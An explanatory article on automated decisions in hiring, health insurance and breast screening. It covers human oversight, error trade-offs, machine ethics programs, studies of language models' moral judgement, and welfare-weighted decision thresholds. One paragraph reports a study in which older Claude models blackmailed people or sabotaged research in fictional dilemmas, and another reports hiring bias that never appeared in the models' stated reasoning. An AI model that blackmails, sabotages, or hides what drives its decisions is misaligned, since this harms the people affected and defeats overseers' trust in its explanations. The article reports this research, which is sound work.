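# Automated decisions about employment, insurance and health care: machine ethics and the case for and against human involvement

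## Which decisions are automated, and where can a human take part?

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation makes or shapes a decision about a person. Employers use them to sort job applications, health insurers use them to judge whether a treatment qualifies for payment, and hospitals use them to predict which patients are at risk or to flag suspicious scans. Some of this software learns its scoring from past cases, and some follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats both as automated decision-making.

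People who write about these systems disagree about whether the software can weigh the welfare of the people it sorts or can only predict whatever number its developers chose. They also disagree about whether a human should take part in the decision even where the software makes fewer mistakes, and whether humans who do take part catch the software's errors.

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose behaviour reflects moral considerations. Its methods range from programs that reason from written moral principles to formulas that weight harm to the person concerned. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary. The EDPS cites an experiment that found this bias in radiologists at every level of experience.

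Most of these decisions pass through the same stages. An organisation collects data about a person, and software turns the data into a score. The score estimates a target variable, which is the measurable outcome that the system predicts. This outcome is often a stand-in for what matters. For example, an employer who wants good colleagues may have to settle for predicting test results. The system recommends one outcome for scores above a decision threshold and another for scores below it. The recommendation becomes a decision, with or without a human reviewer's agreement. The organisation then notifies the person affected, who may have a right to appeal.

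### How common the systems are

Employers who use AI in personnel work use it most in recruiting, though most employers do not use it there. SHRM, the American professional association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their organisations, 39% used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it in HR. The recruiting figure overstates how many employers let software judge applicants, because SHRM lists writing job adverts and scheduling interviews among the most common uses, along with screening résumés. In the European Union, only 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to official statistics in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

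Health insurers are further along. American state regulators surveyed 93 of them in the winter of 2024–25 and found that 84% were using AI somewhere in their business, according to the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the NAIC, the regulators' national association. Some use it for prior authorization, the approval that a doctor or patient must get from an insurer before it will cover a treatment. Of 76 companies selling individual medical policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve these requests, and 29 of them had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny requests, but only four had it in production and the other five were still at the research stage. The survey's summary counts all nine when it says that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", which overstates current use.

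In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the federal health technology office, ASTP (2025). They used it most to predict the course of inpatients' illnesses, while its use for billing and scheduling grew fastest. Adoption also depends on size and money. Healthcare Dive reported that 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

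### A job application

*Key findings*, an account of hiring practice by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The company first checks that applicants meet the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK. Some employers do this with "kill questions", which allow only a yes or a no, and a wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not analyse anything about the candidate. The EDPS would count it, because its definition is wider.

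Everyone who remains takes an assessment that measures personality traits the company thinks desirable for the role. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes what typically follows. The system scores, ranks or filters the applications. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, and applicants who score below the threshold may be rejected before any recruiter sees their application. With a hundred applicants for every place, nearly all of them can expect rejection, so it matters a great deal whether a person reviews the applications below the threshold.

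A British employer must tell applicants when it makes automated decisions about them, and should explain how the tool works. A rejected applicant can ask how the employer reached the decision, contest it, and have a person review it. Applicants can make little use of these rights if they do not know that software made the choice, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found most of the privacy notices it read too vague to inform candidates properly. Many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not set up the necessary safeguards. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* bases these findings on conversations with more than 30 employers who volunteered. Employers with something to hide had little reason to take part, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

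### A request for prior authorization

Medicare, the American federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization on 1 January 2026, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers six states and will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

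CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how requests are handled. A doctor's office sends a request by fax, post or online portal, and it reaches a private technology company that CMS has assigned to the state. The company checks that the treatment is on CMS's list of services vulnerable to fraud and waste, that the doctor practises in the right state, and that the patient belongs to the scheme. It then judges the request against Medicare's coverage rules and issues a provisional affirmation, a partial affirmation, a non-affirmation or, if the request itself is defective, a dismissal. The doctor receives the decision by letter. A doctor may also treat the patient without sending a request, in which case the company examines the claim before Medicare pays.

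CMS does not let software refuse a request on its own, and an appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal (a "non-affirmation"). After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times or ask for a peer-to-peer review, in which they put the case to another clinician. If Medicare later denies the claim, both doctor and patient can appeal.

According to the legal news service Mondaq, the companies earn a percentage of the savings that their reviews generate. This gives them a reason to refuse claims. To try to reduce this incentive, CMS audits determinations, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and can expel a company that gets too many wrong. CMS says a company also earns nothing from a refusal if the claim later succeeds on appeal.

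### A mammogram

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 through the German breast screening programme. Each woman has four images taken. Two radiologists read them independently, and if either sees something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after the conference, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, and a biopsy may follow.

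The software in the study had two thresholds. It tagged scans that it scored as highly unsuspicious, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scan without help, and the software showed an alert, with the suspicious region marked, only if they judged the scan clear. The radiologist could then accept the alert or override it, which means deciding to depart from the system's recommendation. The software gave no recommendation for scans between the two thresholds.

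Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software, so the study was not randomised, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the software. The adjustment was careful, though, and the result agrees with randomised evidence from Sweden.

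A woman whose mammogram is reported as clear has no way of knowing if two readers and a program missed something, so she won't appeal. Any correction has to happen before the result letter goes out.

### Where a person can enter

Properly speaking, a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must act before its recommendation takes effect. People use the phrase far more loosely, for arrangements that differ in which cases a person sees.

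A person always chooses the goal and the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how software in the Swedish MASAI trial scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with one radiologist reading the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10. Whoever set that threshold decided, without seeing any of the scans, how many radiologists would read each one. The choice seems to have been a good one, since *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 29% more cancers found and 44% less reading work.

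A reviewer, the person who checks a system's recommendations, may instead have to approve every case. The German radiologists had to, and they read even the scans tagged normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag. This may be a sensible use of time, or the radiologists may be starting to approve the system's recommendations without really checking them. It is impossible to know which from the timings alone.

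Medicare's rule requires a clinician's involvement only for refusals. Some private insurers work the same way. One told the NAIC that its model either approved a request automatically or passed it to a human, and never denied one. This protects patients from refusal by software alone, but no human sees the mistaken approvals. In hiring, people tend to be involved with the applicants the software accepts. Recruiters interview those who pass, and the ICO found that the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement was most noticeable at rejections. An insurer and an employer can therefore both truthfully say that a human takes part, even though they review opposite outcomes.

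Later still, people can check a sample of decisions, as CMS does in its audits and a few of the British employers did in regular bias reviews of their hiring outcomes. An audit can reveal consistent errors in a system, but it usually comes too late to help the people in the sample and doesn't check decisions about anyone else.

In an appeals process, a person reviews the decision only if the affected person asks, and few do. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or part in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Who hears the appeal may also matter. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds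 goes automatically to an independent body. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed in 2025. The figure was 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which have no automatic outside review. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers review cases more carefully the first time. This is plausible, though the two markets differ in other ways.

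Even a reviewer who signs off every case may add little. The EDPS uses the researcher Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendation. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is operating on its own. The ICO is similarly concerned that tools employers classify as "decision support" may in fact be making the decisions.

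### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the system reports the thing it looks for but the thing is absent. A false negative occurs when the thing is present but the system doesn't report it.

| What the system looks for | False positive, and who bears it | False negative, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable applicant | An unsuitable applicant gets through. The employer loses interview time and may make a poor hire. | A suitable applicant gets a rejection. The applicant loses the job; the employer loses a good worker and never finds out. |
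| A treatment that meets the coverage rules | The insurer pays for care the patient did not need. Insurer and premium-payers (in Medicare, taxpayers) bear the cost, and the patient any side effects. | The insurer refuses care the patient needed. The patient waits, pays or goes without, and the doctor has to argue. |
| Signs of cancer | The clinic recalls a healthy woman. She bears the anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. | The clinic misses a cancer. The woman bears a later diagnosis. |

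Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative depends on what the developers built the software to detect. If an insurer's system is designed to detect fraud, a wrongful refusal is a false positive, so it is safer to ask who is harmed than to rely on the label.

Some of these errors are harder to measure than others. False alarms in screening are easy to count. German clinics recalled 19,330 of the women in the study and found cancer in 2,881, so about 16,400 had further tests but did not have cancer. Missed cancers take longer to discover. They appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next appointment, though not all interval cancers are screening errors. When radiologists reviewed 46 such cases for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, they judged 8 to be plain misses and 19 to be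 true negatives.

Wrongful refusals of treatment come to light mainly through appeals. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed in 2024, or roughly 380,000. KFF cautions that some of the original requests may only have lacked paperwork, and the count covers all refusals, whether or not software was involved. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million refusals that weren't appealed would also have been reversed. There is not even a partial count of wrongful rejections in hiring, because employers never see how the people they rejected would have done the job.

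Changing a threshold, or changing which cases a human reviews, usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans that software tagged as normal. Radiologists read 154,891 of these scans in the group with software support, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Without those readings, the estimated detection rate would have been 16.7% above the rate for ordinary double reading, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,885 false alarms and the reading of some 155,000 scans depends on how much weight each kind of harm deserves, which cannot be determined from accuracy figures.

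## Can a program reason about ethics in such cases?

Researchers in machine ethics have tried to build programs that can weigh one kind of harm against another themselves, case by case.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks it pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in a range of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, of which normal adult humans are the main example, can do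 this too, and also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about something.

A program that ranks job applicants is an ethical impact agent because it affects who gets work, but its calculations need not represent the applicants' interests. The insurer's model that could approve a treatment request but never deny one is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers saw that wrongful refusals hurt patients and removed the option. To be an explicit ethical agent, a claims system would have to represent the patient's pain, the cost to other members and the patient's wishes, and settle a conflict between them that its designers had not foreseen. Moor thought that implicit and explicit agents might sometimes differ only in degree, and he recommended that researchers aim for explicit ones.

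Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the "weaker" kinds of agent are not agents at all. This objection matters if a company wants to blame its software for a bad decision, but it does not affect whether the software can make good ones.

### Top-down and bottom-up design

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) describes two ways to build a program that reasons about ethics. In top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory or a code of rules and turn it into instructions. In bottom-up design, they give the program examples or feedback from which it learns what counts as acceptable.

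People can read and criticise a top-down system's rules, but general rules conflict with one another and have unwanted consequences. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A household robot that followed this law literally might have to leave its owner to prevent accidents around the world. A hiring program with the rule "reject nobody for a reason unrelated to the job" still needs someone to tell it which reasons are related to the job.

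Bottom-up systems can learn distinctions that nobody managed to write down, but they also learn the faults in their examples. A program that learned fairness from recruiters' past decisions would learn their prejudices along with their good sense, and its developers might struggle to tell the two apart. Wallach and Allen therefore favoured hybrids, in which people supply some principles and the machine learns how to apply them.

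### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx was an early hybrid, a prototype adviser for health workers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) concentrated on one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended, and the worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The designers supplied three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, do good, and respect the patient's autonomy (the right to decide for oneself). Each option has a score for each duty, from +2 (fully satisfies it) to −2 (seriously violates it). Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection. He is afraid of all medicines because a relative died shortly after taking one.

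| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Trying again loses only one point on autonomy because the worker questions the patient's decision without overruling it. Accepting his refusal gains only one point because a choice driven by irrational fear is not fully the patient's own. If he refused because of long-standing religious beliefs, accepting would gain two points, and the difference on autonomy would be −3.

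Ethicists then judge that the worker should try again with the frightened patient and accept the religious patient's refusal. The program receives the differences in each case along with the verdict. It also receives each case reversed, as an example of a wrong answer.

It then uses inductive logic programming to learn how to rank the duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how this works in MedEthEx's successor. The program starts with a rule so loose that it endorses every option. It raises the minimum difference that the rule requires on each duty until the rule excludes all the wrong answers. If the rule now excludes a right answer too, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

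MedEthEx learned its rule from four cases. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. Only 18 cases are possible, since the program uses two levels of autonomy and three levels each of harm and benefit. The rule answered the other 14, and ethicists agreed with those answers.

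A simpler program might have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the scores. Anderson and Anderson report a formal proof that this cannot work in general, and the refusal cases show why. Let *h* be the weight on avoiding harm and *a* the weight on autonomy, and suppose that no benefit is at stake. If the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the harm is slight, the differences are +2 and −2. The rule requires trying again, so *h* must be greater than *a*. If the decision is fully autonomous and the harm is severe, the differences are +4 and −3. The rule requires accepting the decision, so 4*h* must be less than 3*a*, which makes *h* less than three quarters of *a*. No pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions, because the rule treats full autonomy as a veto, which a fixed weight cannot represent.

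The main weakness of MedEthEx is that people make most of the difficult judgments before the program starts. Somebody has to decide whether a patient's fear makes his choice less than fully autonomous, and how bad the harm would be. An insurer that scored the harm of delaying a scan at zero could apply a good rule and still treat its members badly.

GenEth, the successor, infers duties from cases instead of starting with a fixed list. An ethicist enters the cases and says which features matter in each, and the program adds a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases look identical but have opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. To test the resulting principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, refusal of treatment, search and rescue,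 and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

That figure is a little inflated, because about 60% of the dilemmas were ones the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Still, there was no dilemma on which a majority disagreed with the program. The most contested domain was refusal of treatment, where Anderson and Anderson think an autonomous system is less likely to operate because the question is so sensitive.

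### How language models judge

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are largely bottom-up. They learn from huge amounts of text, and developers then adjust them with feedback and sometimes with written principles. They can read a description of the case in ordinary prose, so nobody has to score duties for them.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a dilemma that earlier researchers had put to people. Two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while the other has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. On a five-point scale, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, close to people's rating of 4.42.

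The people and the models disagreed about how to allocate the kidney. Among the people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the habit. Models that reason at length before answering did so only 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. Most models chose a random draw in nearly every trial, even when the researchers reworded that option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance".

This should not count as a failure of moral reasoning, because ethicists disagree about whether past behaviour should be held against a patient, and the models' choices were consistent with their rating of the practice as unfair. But Hosseini and colleagues warn that doctors who see that a model's answers about a patient's responsibility match their own view may wrongly assume that its recommendation takes that responsibility into account.

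In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models and 25 American physicians on 50 treatment dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that served different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But when the researchers asked each model about every case ten times, 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases.

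The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to different values. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, put between 6.1% and 12.8% of their weight on patient autonomy, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The exact figures depend on how people label the options, and when other physicians relabelled them, the top-ranked value changed for half of the models. A more robust finding was that some models were much further from the physicians than others. A hospital that chose one of these outlying models could get one much more likely than its doctors to recommend overriding a patient who refuses treatment.

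Chandak and colleagues then reworded the cases for three of the models. Fewer than 9% of recommendations changed, compared with 3% when they asked the original question again. When they reversed the ethical content of the key sentences, 23% changed, so the models were responding to more than the wording. But more than three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same, which suggests that other features of the case, perhaps the medical facts, often determined the recommendation.

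A language model's moral verdict depends more on who tells the story than on the exact wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday disputes. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same prompt would. Retelling the same events from a different point of view reversed 24.3%. These were personal quarrels, not insurance claims, but an insurer also relies on someone's account of a patient, and the patient's doctor and the company's reviewer may describe the same facts differently.

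Consistent verdicts would not prove that a model's judgement was good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model by having it judge its own moral arguments. They concluded that developers can make a model's verdicts less sensitive to the order of the material without improving its moral judgement.

To measure the quality of a judgement, researchers need cases with accepted answers, which are rare in ethics. Mass-casualty triage has such cases because medical staff train on standard exercises. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025) tested six models on 87 questions from these exercises. Telling the models to reason as utilitarians, who aim for the best overall outcome, lowered the scores of three models. Telling them to follow an ethics of duty also lowered the scores of three. The models are from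 the era of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the results give reason not to assume that adding an ethical theory to a model's instructions will improve its decisions.

In hiring, the usual test is whether a model treats equally qualified applicants alike. Earlier research suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions stopped working when the task included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could infer race from clues such as the applicant's college, and the bias did not appear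 in their written reasoning.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested language models on 100 everyday dilemmas. One version stated a person's race and gender, and the other required the model to work them out from a logic puzzle. Decisions against the person were 4.4 percentage points more common in the puzzle version, even when the model had solved the puzzle correctly. Three of the models shifted the other way, so an employer would have to test the model it planned to use on applications like those it receives.

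Ethical training can sometimes carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* in which older versions of Anthropic's model Claude could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical problems, worked equally well and also improved results on a separate, broader audit. The researchers measured the model's own misconduct, so it remains to be shown that the same training would make a model better at weighing a patient's interests.

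### Objections and replies

A program can learn from experts only if they agree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree. When experts do disagree, GenEth can at least show whether they differ over which features matter, how strongly those features are present or how much weight they deserve.

This is a good reply for medication reminders, but a hospital or an insurer cannot set aside every contested case. Disagreement also starts earlier than the Andersons' method assumes. When Chandak and colleagues asked physicians whether each treatment option promoted, violated or did not affect a given value, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all. In MedEthEx's terms, the physicians would have disagreed about the scores before they got to ranking the duties.

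Human decision-makers have no agreed standard either. A patient with a difficult choice gets the values of whichever doctor is on duty, but can seek a second opinion from another doctor, whose values may differ. A hospital that relies on one model gives every patient the same values. Using several models might help if they really differ, but someone would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models agreed on 79% of 59 medical dilemmas.

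Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two deeper objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their arguments also apply to insurance claims and job applications. The first is that nobody can codify moral judgement, because it takes judgement to see what matters in a situation the rules' writers did not foresee.

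In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor accepts for the sake of argument that no algorithm gives the right answer in every situation. People act ethically without one, he says, so engineers might give a machine whatever imperfect procedure people use. He considers machines' lack of common sense a more serious problem. Language models have since weakened both objections. Nobody gave the models in the kidney study a rule about ignorance, yet they assigned much less responsibility to patients who had no way of knowing the risks. The objection about algorithms still applies to MedEthEx and to any insurer that hopes to reduce fairness to a checklist.

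Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. They argue that it matters morally why someone acts, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons because it has no beliefs or desires of the kind this requires. For example, a recruiter who rejects only unqualified applicants, but does it because he enjoys humiliating them, gives each applicant the correct result but still treats them wrongly.

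The example shows that bad reasons are objectionable, but software does not enjoy humiliating anyone. It may have no reasons at all, and that is not always a problem. A lottery has no reasons either, but about a third of the people in the kidney study preferred one. If a lottery is fair, it is because the people who chose it had good reasons. In the same way, a decision may be good without a moral agent making it, as long as people designed and adopted the system for reasons they can defend. Moor similarly points out that a chess program plays good chess without being conscious.

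This reply works best for cases the designers foresaw. If an applicant has an unexplained gap in her work history because she was caring for a dying parent, and nobody considered such gaps when building the system, no person has judged whether the gap should count against her. An employer could ask the software for its reasons, and Moor thought a machine's justifications would be the best evidence of its competence. With GenEth, an ethicist can trace each answer to a clause of the principle and to the cases behind it. A language model's explanation is much weaker evidence, because Karvonen and Marks found biases that never appeared in the models' written reasoning. A separate question, about dignity and responsibility, is whether an applicant is owed a human decision even when the machine's is correct.

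Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubt that anyone needs moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine the usual arguments for building them, including that they would prevent harm, earn public trust and reason better than people do. They find none of these convincing, and argue that companies should not develop such machines commercially until someone offers better reasons. In their view, preventing injury is a matter of safety, and engineers can make machines safe without giving them moral reasoning.

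In practice, safety engineering can often protect people from a bad program, even one with little understanding of ethics. For example, a rule can send every proposed refusal to a clinician. But safety engineering is most useful when one of the options is safe. If there is one kidney and two patients, or one job and a hundred applicants, every option leaves somebody worse off, and any system that ranks them gives some interests priority over others. Developers who never discuss these priorities still set them when they choose the target variable and the threshold. There is therefore a case for making the weight given to each interest explicit, perhaps in a formula for welfare, whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

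## How can human welfare be written into the decision rule?

An insurer can give a patient's welfare a definite weight by building it into the decision threshold. Suppose the insurer's system estimates *p*, the probability that a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. Let *H* be the net harm of wrongly refusing the treatment, which is the patient's pain, worse health and lost earnings, minus the money the refusal saves. Let *C* be the harm of wrongly approving it, including the price of the treatment and any side effects.

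Approving is a mistake only if the treatment is unnecessary, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is a mistake only if the treatment is necessary, so its expected cost is *pH*. The insurer should approve when refusing would cost more:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the rule is to approve when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is $40,000 and *C* is $10,000, the threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. The insurer should approve some treatments that are probably unnecessary, because a wrongful refusal does four times as much damage as a wrongful approval.

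Suppose the insurer ignores the patient and counts only what a wrongful refusal costs the company, say a one-in-four chance of a $10,000 appeal. It then uses $2,500 in place of *H*, and the threshold rises to 10,000/12,500, or 0.8.

The two rules agree about claims below 0.2 and above 0.8. Between those scores, the insurer refuses claims that it would approve if it counted harm to the patient. If 1,000 claims each score 0.5, refusing them all leaves 500 patients without treatment they need, at a cost of $20 million. Approving them all wastes $5 million on the other 500. Refusal looks cheaper in the insurer's own accounts, which show $1.25 million in appeal costs if it refuses the claims and $5 million in waste if it approves them.

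The software's estimates in this example are correct. Exactly half of the patients with a score of 0.5 need the treatment, so a reviewer who checked the scores would find no error. Better predictions would still reduce the number of claims that fall between the thresholds. If the software could tell the patients who need the treatment from those who don't, their scores would move towards 1 and 0 respectively.

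The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *C*, so the people setting it don't have to assign a monetary value to pain. They only have to say how many unnecessary treatments the insurer should fund to avoid one wrongful refusal. Conversely, a threshold *t* implies that *H*/*C* is (1 − *t*)/*t*. The same reasoning applies to the German mammograms that software tagged as normal, which had 1,885 false alarms for 20 cancers. A clinic that keeps radiologists reading such mammograms must think that finding one cancer is worth at least 94 false alarms, plus the reading time.

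A single threshold is rarely right for every treatment, because *H* varies so much. If refusal would endanger a patient's life, *H* might be $990,000, and the threshold would be 0.01.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Choosing a good threshold does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is American software that selected patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to this software for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They could see its input data, its scores, the outcome it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

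The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which stood in for their need for care.

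At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. A simulation of a fairer selection replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

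The software nevertheless predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. Someone who cannot get to a clinic costs little, so software that predicts costs accurately will give them a low score even if they are ill.

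To see how much the target variable mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

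Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but the group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending. This matters if the programme is meant to save money, so a hospital has to decide what the programme is for before it can say which model is best.

The doctors who made the final choice corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each band.

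When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began an unpaid collaboration to put a better measure into a later version. The 84% reduction comes from a test on past data. It shows that the bias was repairable, but patients would benefit only once hospitals used the new version.

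Hiring software can have the same fault. Obermeyer and colleagues note that it often predicts past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which are affected by race and gender bias. If an employer trains a model on a prejudiced manager's ratings, it will accurately predict whom that manager would rate highly.

The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would gain the most from extra care, but some moderately sick people gain much more than some very sick people. Even a perfect measure of illness would therefore not show which patients a programme would help most. To choose those patients, a hospital has to estimate how each would fare with and without the programme.

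### Adding up people's gains

Once an organisation has estimated what each person would gain, it needs a way to compare gains that go to different people. Economists use a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one number. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write it as

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u* is a person's welfare and *w* is the weight that society gives it. With equal weights, the formula is utilitarian, and an extra unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. At the other extreme is a function named after the philosopher John Rawls, which puts all the weight on whoever is worst off. Other choices lie in between and give extra weight to people who have less.

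Suppose a hospital has one place on a programme, which would raise Ann's welfare from 50 to 60 or Ben's from 20 to 26. With equal weights, Ann gets the place because she gains 10 and Ben only 6. The Rawlsian function gives it to Ben. If the hospital gives Ben's welfare twice the weight of Ann's, his gain counts as 12 and he gets the place, as he would at any weight above 10/6 (about 1.67) times hers.

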